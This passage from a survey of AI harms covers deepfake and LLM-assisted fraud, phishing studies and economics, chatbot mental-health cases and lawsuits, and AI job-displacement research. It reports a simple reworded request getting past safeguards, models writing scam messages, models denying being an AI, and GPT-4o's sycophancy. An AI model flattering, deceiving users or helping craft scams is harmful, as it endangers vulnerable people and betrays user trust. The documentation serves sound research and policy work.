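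In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) relied on the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against displaying a false number, which would have applied equally to a human impressionist. In February the FCC had ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls covered cloned voices. It also fined Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls but said it had no part in producing them. The Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot* reported that New Hampshire's attorney general had brought 26 criminal charges against Kramer. A jury acquitted him in 2025.

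Brundage and colleagues included voice imitation in their 2018 report because they were writing about AI in general. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 list and the GPT-4 system card dealt with models that produce text. A developer could have passed every test based on those two documents without making the Arup fraud or the calls any harder to carry out. Someone may have used a chatbot to draft the message to Arup or the script for the calls, but investigators have not said so.

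### Cheaper tailoring, translation and conversation

Language models also let fraudsters write a different message for every recipient at almost no cost. Heiding and Lermen (2025) point out in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that the models can translate fluently and keep up a conversation for weeks. A gang therefore no longer needs staff who write good English.

Long conversations matter most in romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a stranger online, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run much of this fraud with trafficked workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and won their trust,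 mostly by following scripts. Managers took over to ask for money. The interviewees said that syndicates already used language models widely, including for translation.

The researchers then tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. They trusted the model more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. Those percentages represent only about ten people and four people, and the volunteers had agreed to talk to strangers. Complying with a request in a study is also very different from handing over one's savings. Still, the result suggests that a model could do much of the work that syndicates now force people to do. Replacing those workers would also remove the need for large compounds, which police can raid.

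### Who clicks

Researchers have measured phishing more directly than most other misuse, by sending people fake emails and counting how many click the link. In an early experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding and Park, 2024) found that emails written by GPT-4 drew more clicks than generic ones but far fewer than emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules.

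*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automated the whole process of spear phishing. It searched the web for each target, wrote a profile, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a matching email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at a university, which started with only email addresses and used models that an attacker could run privately.

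| Study | People | Generic email | Email by human experts or tailored by hand | Email by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and Park | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | not tested | not tested | 11% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

Heiding and colleagues concluded that the model performed as well as human experts. The click rate was 54% for the model's emails and 56% when a person checked and edited them. But each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% interval for a rate of 54% is roughly 35% to 73%. The comparison also favoured the model, because it researched each recipient separately, while the experts wrote one email offering students research work and sent it to their whole group. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, people who tailored their emails individually got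 more than twice as many clicks as the models.

The absolute rates differ for other reasons too. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers who expected targeted marketing, while Czybik and colleagues ran their test as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Czybik's team also deliberately used ordinary models and did little to refine the instructions, so a determined attacker could probably exceed their 10%.

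Heiding and Lermen tested model-written emails on older people, who lose more to online fraud than any other age group in the FBI's figures. They sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked a link. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the model made the emails more dangerous. One of the 12, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

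The same study tested each of six models with 40 requests for scam messages. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, while each of the other four complied with at least one type of request 70% of the time or more. Meta's chatbot wrote an offer of free coffee for seniors even though the request stated the goal was to "scam users for money". Fraudsters rarely need to state their intent. In the 2024 study, replacing "phishing email" with "email" was enough to get past most models' safeguards.

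### The return on a thousand messages

Fraudsters care more about profit than click rates. Heiding and colleagues use an industry estimate that a fraudster makes $136 from each victim. They found no credible figure for the share of people who lose money after clicking a link in a fraudulent email, so they used a rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%. On these assumptions, each click is worth about $3.20 (0.0235 × $136).

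Sending each email costs about a cent, because the fraudster has to keep buying new web domains to get past spam filters. Researching and writing a tailored email by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes, which comes to $3.10 at the average Russian wage they use. Czybik and colleagues' models did it for three cents. With the click rates from their experiment, the results are as follows:

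| Method | Clicks | Income | Cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass mail | 39 | $125 | $10 | $115 |
| Tailored by hand | 242 | $773 | $3,110 | −$2,337 |
| Tailored by a model | 100 | $320 | $40 | $280 |

Tailoring messages by hand gets the most clicks but also loses the most money. It breaks even only if each victim is worth about $550 to the attacker, and it is more profitable than using a model only above about $920. A fraud as large as the one against Arup would justify weeks of human work with or without a model. Models make the most difference for people with a few hundred dollars to lose, who were previously not worth an attacker's time to research. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that automation would expose such people.

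The 2.35% figure is a guess, and the true rate may differ between the three methods. The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money and the cost of building the program, which Heiding and colleagues put at about $16,000. At $280 per thousand messages, it would take around 58,000 emails to recover that cost. Mass mail remains attractive to someone with millions of addresses and no technical skill.

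### Counting the cases

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, collected 191 real cases of misuse from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. Scams and fraud accounted for 18%, behind attempts to sway public opinion (27%) and to make money from content such as mass-produced articles (21%). Most cases took little technical skill.

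Marchal and colleagues recorded 56 uses of AI to impersonate a real person, including the Arup and Biden cases. Audio featured in 28, video in 21, images in 4 and text in 3. The count for text may understate the part language models play in impersonation, because a faked email from a bank doesn't make the news as a faked president does, and its recipient usually cannot tell that a machine wrote it. They also warn that journalists prefer sensational incidents.

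According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans filed just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The report labels 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, accounted for $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in a single case.

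The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a fake fund that advertised "AI trading" might get the label even if the fraudsters used no AI. Victims who spent three months talking to a chatbot would not mention AI if they took the chatbot for a person, so their complaints would not get the label. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud as a sign that many victims do not realize AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. The figures also cannot be used to identify a trend, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

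AI developers hold the conversations in which customers draft scams, so they can see evidence that victims cannot. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks by October 2025, and Anthropic described similar work, as Heiding and Lermen note. These reports, like OpenAI's later ones from 2026, also cover other misuse, such as influence operations, so the number of networks is not a count of frauds. Developers also rarely learn whether anyone paid. The FBI records losses but seldom learns which tool the fraudster used. Neither can see much of what a fraudster does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

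### Why fraud has no capability threshold

Researchers had named fraud as a risk of AI by 2018, and OpenAI had caught customers using GPT-3 for spam by 2022. Yet neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's safety framework has a capability threshold for fraud. OpenAI's former persuasion category came closest, since its "medium" level mentioned scams.

Difficulty of measurement does not explain this, because phishing is easier to study than biological uplift. Researchers can compare phishing emails in a controlled trial with thousands of people and observe the real behaviour, at least up to the click. Trials of biological uplift have to use harmless substitutes and far fewer participants.

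The size of each loss is a better explanation. Americans reported about $21 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, of which less than $1 billion was labelled as AI-related, far below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI's framework requires. Fraud would probably also fail to meet the framework's requirement that a harm be new. These losses can add up to a very large sum over a decade without any single event that counts as a catastrophe under a framework.

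A threshold would also be hard to act on. Heiding and colleagues write that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, and fake restaurant reviews pose the same difficulty. The problem is worse in a long conversation, because a scammer can send messages that are harmless in themselves, such as one asking how someone's day went. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three common filters, Llama Guard 3, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, and none detected any of them.

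### Stopping the payment

A filter can rarely recognize a fraudulent message, so much of the defence relies on other measures, which don't require knowing whether the fraudster used AI. Banks can decline a suspicious payment, as the retired doctor's did. An FBI team tries to recover transferred money, which works best if victims report the fraud quickly. The bureau also says its Operation Level Up, which targets cryptocurrency investment scams, has prevented more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024.

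Companies can require staff to confirm large payments through a separate channel. Arup's employee discovered the fraud by checking with headquarters, and checking before the first transfer would probably have prevented it. Czybik and colleagues recommend that organizations publish less personal information alongside email addresses and include tailored phishing emails in staff training. Because some people will always click, they also recommend technical safeguards that limit the damage afterward.

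Developers ban accounts used for fraud and train models to refuse obviously fraudulent requests. They also try to stop models from posing as people, but Gressel and colleagues found that models from all the major vendors would deny being an AI even when instructed to disclose it. Heiding and Lermen consider voluntary efforts insufficient and suggest that governments require companies to monitor for misuse, and perhaps make them liable for losses that better safeguards would have prevented. Victims would then have to prove that the fraudster used a particular company's model, which they can seldom do.

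Models can also help potential victims. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that it would rarely block legitimate mail, and an attacker can use the same model to rewrite a phishing email until it passes. Heiding and Lermen therefore have more confidence in digital signatures that prove who sent a message, which would work however well the message was written.

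## Mental health: harm to the user

A chatbot can harm its user over hundreds of messages without anyone intending it. A romance-baiting gang may also send hundreds of messages that look harmless one by one, but it intends to take the victim's money. A lonely or suicidal person usually wants comfort or advice from a chatbot, and the developer wants a satisfied customer. Harm to that person is mostly accidental rather than misuse, although a developer that ignored warnings about it may have been negligent.

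Refusal training is a poor remedy for these harms. If a user says they want to die, replying "I can't help with that" may leave them more alone. A model may also respond well to that message on the first evening but, after two months of nightly conversations, agree with the user that their family will never understand them.

### Early warnings

The worry that talking to a computer could harm a user's mental health is older than language models. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

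Weidinger and colleagues listed misplaced trust in chatbots as a risk in 2021, and the GPT-4 system card later warned of overreliance. In February 2023, before that card appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend, to stop using Italian users' personal data. It cited risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. The next month, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

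Public tests soon included the subject. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) published 939 questions that they thought a responsible model should not simply answer. They complained that earlier tests had overlooked mental health crises and psychological manipulation, and that one earlier dataset had labelled a chatbot's claim to feel lonely as safe. About an eighth of their questions concern these subjects. Of these, 67 are listed under "mental health or overreliance crisis", including questions about self-harm and ways of coping, and in the other 50 the user treats the chatbot as a human.

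Wang and colleagues counted a reply as safe if the model refused, disputed the user's assumption, or gave general advice with a disclaimer. A model could therefore get full marks on the 67 crisis questions by refusing them all, as it could on questions about bombs. Each test was also a single question and answer, so it could not show how a model would treat someone who came back every night.

### Character.AI

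Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app let people talk to chatbots that played characters, most of them created by other users. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October.

Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Garcia alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that it had encouraged him to take his own life. She accused the company of negligence and also argued for strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a dangerous product even if nobody proves that it was careless.

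The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead and said she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She had to assume for this ruling that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence for them.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms, Dawn reported. The court dismissed the Florida suit without deciding whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

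Character.AI had by then barred users under 18 from open-ended chat. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and looked for a buyer, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because the company had also struggled to earn money.

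### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that the updated model gave praise for almost anything, and posted examples in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the signals that reward a model's replies in training. Suppose a user says they plan to quit their job tomorrow and sell candles. One reply congratulates them and another asks how much they have saved. If more people click thumbs-up on the congratulations, training makes such replies more common, even if the question would have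 served users better. OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's routine tests had found no problems with the update, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it relied on the favourable results. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy since at least 2022, and OpenAI had mentioned it in the GPT-4 system card, but it did not affect release decisions until after this update had gone wrong. OpenAI promised that such problems could block future launches, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a score.

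Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests show that a developer may find it hard to withdraw a model after users have come to rely on it, but they don't show that the attachment was harmful, since people also object to losing harmless things they like.

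### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* sets out the family's allegations. The organization advised their lawyers, so it is not a neutral source. According to the study, Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and over several months confided suicidal thoughts to it. ChatGPT allegedly mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, discouraged him from talking to his family and kept asking follow-up questions. Meanwhile, self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold. If that is right, OpenAI's software flagged the danger in individual messages, but nothing stopped the conversation. The family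 also claims in the complaint that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. The admission was about ChatGPT in general rather than Raine's case. In its November answer to the court, reported by NBC News, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product, meaning that he had broken its terms of use, though he was not trying to hurt anyone else.

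After more families sued, a Superior Court of California order of 3 February 2026 brought *Raine* and 11 other suits together before one court in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's father opposed it. The lawyers who had requested it argued that ChatGPT's design made people psychologically dependent, citing features such as its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. The order dealt only with how the courts would handle the cases and did not rule on those claims.

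In 2026 state governments sued OpenAI too, first Florida in June and then eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight suits as mainly about deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and others that its products were safe when they were harmful, and that it used sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people using them. A deception claim depends largely on what the company said and knew, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

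The main claims stood as follows in late 2026:

| Claim | First filed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google | October 2024 | settled in January 2026, terms undisclosed |
| Raine against OpenAI | August 2025 | pending in San Francisco |
| Other coordinated suits against OpenAI | from 2025 | pending; 33 suits in all, including *Raine* |
| Nine states against OpenAI | June and October 2026 | pending in state courts |
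| Suit over Google's chatbot Gemini and a 13-year-old girl | reported November 2026 | at an early stage |

The figure of 33 comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports that the Gemini suit alleges the chatbot helped the girl plan her suicide.

### Products and causes

Two legal questions will decide many of these cases: whether a chatbot is a "product" and whether it caused the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, which strict product liability may not cover. Plaintiffs can claim negligence without showing that a chatbot is a product, but they still have to show that it caused the harm.

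Causation is hard to establish because many of the users were already unwell. A person who is becoming suicidal may talk to a chatbot more for that reason. The transcript can show that the chatbot gave terrible replies, but not what would have happened if it had given good ones or if the person had never used it. Investigators had the same difficulty with the bombers who consulted chatbots, but the transcripts in mental health cases are often much longer and may show a person's plans changing in response to what the chatbot wrote.

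The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, opposes strict liability. He thinks courts see the people a system has harmed but not those it has helped, so their rulings could discourage systems that do more good than harm. A supporter of strict liability could answer that a company with many satisfied users can afford to compensate the few it injures. McGinnis's objection is much weaker against a negligence claim, because a developer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

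### How many people are affected

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users that the company reported that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
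| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to 2.96 million people. The same person can also appear week after week, so multiplying a figure by 52 would greatly exaggerate the number affected in a year.

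Rare signs are hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would flag about 800,000 people a week, more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its numbers significantly. A detector could also miss people, because some who are in danger never mention it.

The estimates also don't show the cause. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, so many suicidal people will use any service with hundreds of millions of users, whether or not it makes anyone worse. The estimates do show how much the quality of the replies matters. If ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of the people in the second row, that would be 12,000 people a week.

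### Loneliness

Many more people use chatbots for company than reach a crisis. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media reported the results in November 2026 in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, but those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

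This does not show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and a quarter of the other 800 use a chatbot as a friend, then 100 of the 300 users are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). Users are then more than twice as likely to be lonely, even though chatbots have no effect.

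Chatbot users can be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots help. If 20 of the 100 lonely users stopped being lonely because of the chatbot, 27% of users would still be lonely, almost double the rate among non-users. Chatbots could also be making some users lonelier, and a survey taken at one moment would look much the same.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and other researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

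That result is a correlation, even though the experiment was randomized. Participants were assigned a type of chatbot at random, but they decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for hours because of it. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

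The comparisons with random assignment gave less alarming but more mixed results. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but tended to lead to less emotional dependence. Voice versions at first seemed to do better than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In a companion study, OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. An average over all users could therefore look reassuring even if that group was doing badly.

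### Evidence of benefit

Some trials have found that chatbots help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They took 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave a random half of them access for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among those with access, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression, and anxiety symptoms by an average of 31% in people with anxiety. Both drops were significantly larger than on the waiting list.

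People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from attention or from expecting to get better. Staff also watched Therabot's conversations and could step in, which does not normally happen with a general-purpose chatbot. The trial is good evidence that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help people with real symptoms, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI.

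In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Their longest experiment lasted a week.

These benefits don't rule out harm from heavy use. Someone who feels better after an hour with a chatbot every evening might therefore stop calling friends. A one-week trial would record the relief but could miss the lost friendships, which might take a year to show. Researchers would have to follow randomly assigned groups for much longer to find out which effect is larger, and for whom.

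### New tests

OpenAI began to publish figures for sycophancy with GPT-5 in August 2025. In October it reported working with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad replies to people in distress. An updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 91% of the time in deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The figure for emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97%. The clinicians agreed with one another about which replies were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

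OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for every new model, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The announcement came about four years after Weidinger and colleagues named emotional reliance as a risk, and more than two years after the Italian order against Replika.

Anthropic's results from December 2025 show why the length of a conversation matters. Its model Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56% of longer test conversations. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on single messages and 86% on longer conversations. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who ran only the single-message test would have seen almost no room for improvement. Both tests resemble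 a scripted crisis more than months of real companionship with a model, which is hard to reproduce before a release.

### Age checks and laws

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying stricter settings to those it judges to be minors. Adults mistaken for minors have to give up some privacy to prove their age and get the ordinary version back.

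The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

California passed SB 243 the following month, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, and exempts software used only for purposes such as customer service. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must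 refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243 deals better with a crisis than with the months that lead up to it. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night may never see the three-hour reminder. The duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, so a child who gives a false age may get only the protections for adults. From July 2027 operators will have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these counts won't show whether the referrals helped.

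New York had brought in a similar law in November 2025. Washington and Oregon passed their own in 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Washington's law also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors attached to a chatbot. This restriction may require operators to change how a chatbot behaves in ordinary conversation, while they could comply with a rule about crisis referrals by adding a hotline number.

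## Job displacement

Job loss is a structural harm in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, since a chatbot can put a translator out of work simply by translating well. The public worried about machines taking jobs throughout the 2010s. Economists did most of the research on the subject, and the main papers on AI safety and malicious use did not cover it.

### The 47% figure

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a program on these labels to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated, based on how much the work required skills that computers lacked, such as dexterity, originality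 and persuasion. They classed any occupation above 70% as high risk.

Frey and Osborne estimated only how many jobs computers might be able to do within perhaps a decade or two, but people often quoted the result as a forecast that half of all jobs would vanish. Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate, which also depends on wages, the price of the machines and the law. American unemployment was below 4% ten years later, but that does not refute their estimate. Their ranking of occupations has proved less accurate. They gave telemarketers a 99% probability of being automatable and writers and software developers about 4% each, but language models turned out to be good at writing and programming.

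In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to Frey and Osborne's estimates because people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but about three-quarters of those clerks had jobs that involved teamwork or face-to-face contact. Using a survey of what individual workers did, Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They still relied on Frey and Osborne's judgements about which occupations were automatable, so their lower figure is not an independent check of those judgements.

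The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) quoted both numbers. It also estimated that self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. It recommended education, retraining and better support for people between jobs. It did not suggest that developers test a system's effect on employment before releasing it.

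### What an exposure score measures

In March 2022, OpenAI published a research agenda for studying how programs that write code, such as its own Codex, affect productivity, employment, skills, prices and inequality. A year later, within days of GPT-4's release, researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published *GPTs are GPTs*. The second "GPTs" stands for "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine. *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19%.

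The researchers started from an American government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it took, with no loss of quality. In the version of the score that economists use most, a task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is roughly the average of its task scores. For example, if an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and two score 1, four score 0.5 and four score 0, its exposure is 0.4.

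An exposed worker will not necessarily lose their job. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators, and a model halves the time they need for 60% of their work. Each document now takes 30% less time, so 70 translators could handle the same number of documents. But the agency can charge less. If lower prices bring in 43% more documents, it needs all 100 translators again, and if demand doubles, it has to hire 40 more. The exposure score is the same in all these cases because it does not include how customers respond to lower prices.

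Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in French firms. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, they report that firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI, and that occupations which other researchers had classed as replaceable by AI expanded. Employment grew when firms used AI for computer security and shrank when they used it for administrative processes. These results do not settle what happens to employment in the whole economy, because firms that adopt a new technology may be the ones that were about to grow anyway, and a growing firm can take work from competitors.

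### Amodei's forecast

In an interview published by Axios on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Neither Frey and Osborne nor *GPTs are GPTs* had forecast actual job losses by a specific date.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, answered in June that the company had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level workers wholesale. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that more productive companies hire more people. Others suspected that Amodei's warning was advertising, since a firm would pay a lot for software that can do the work of half its junior staff. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion over GPT-2. Amodei's suggestion of a tax on AI companies' revenue, including Anthropic's, counts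 against the suspicion, although Anthropic would pay nothing unless a government adopted the tax.

Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The same month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected the first effects on junior jobs and internships that year. In February Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected real displacement too, but said some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. France's Treasury directorate, the DG Trésor, made the same point about employers in June.

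### Young workers in American payrolls

The most detailed evidence on such forecasts comes from ADP, a payroll company whose American client firms employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They used the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* to divide occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

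The economists found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment since 2022 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. The economists therefore report that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (89 is 19% less than 110). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

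Roughly half of the 19% comes from growth in less exposed work, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%. Firms hired fewer young people in exposed occupations but did not dismiss more of them, and departures there fell at least as much as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed, though the pay figures leave out bonuses and company shares.

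Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Anthropic sorts these requests by whether people hand a task over to Claude or ask for help doing it themselves. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but did not follow the same pattern where they mostly asked for help. One possible reason young workers are affected most is that models have learned much of what universities teach by training on textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

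These losses are far smaller than Amodei's forecast, though most of the five years he gave have yet to pass. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody found other work, total employment would fall by less than 3%. The 10% to 20% unemployment he forecast would therefore require heavy losses among older workers too, which the payroll data do not yet show.

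### Other explanations

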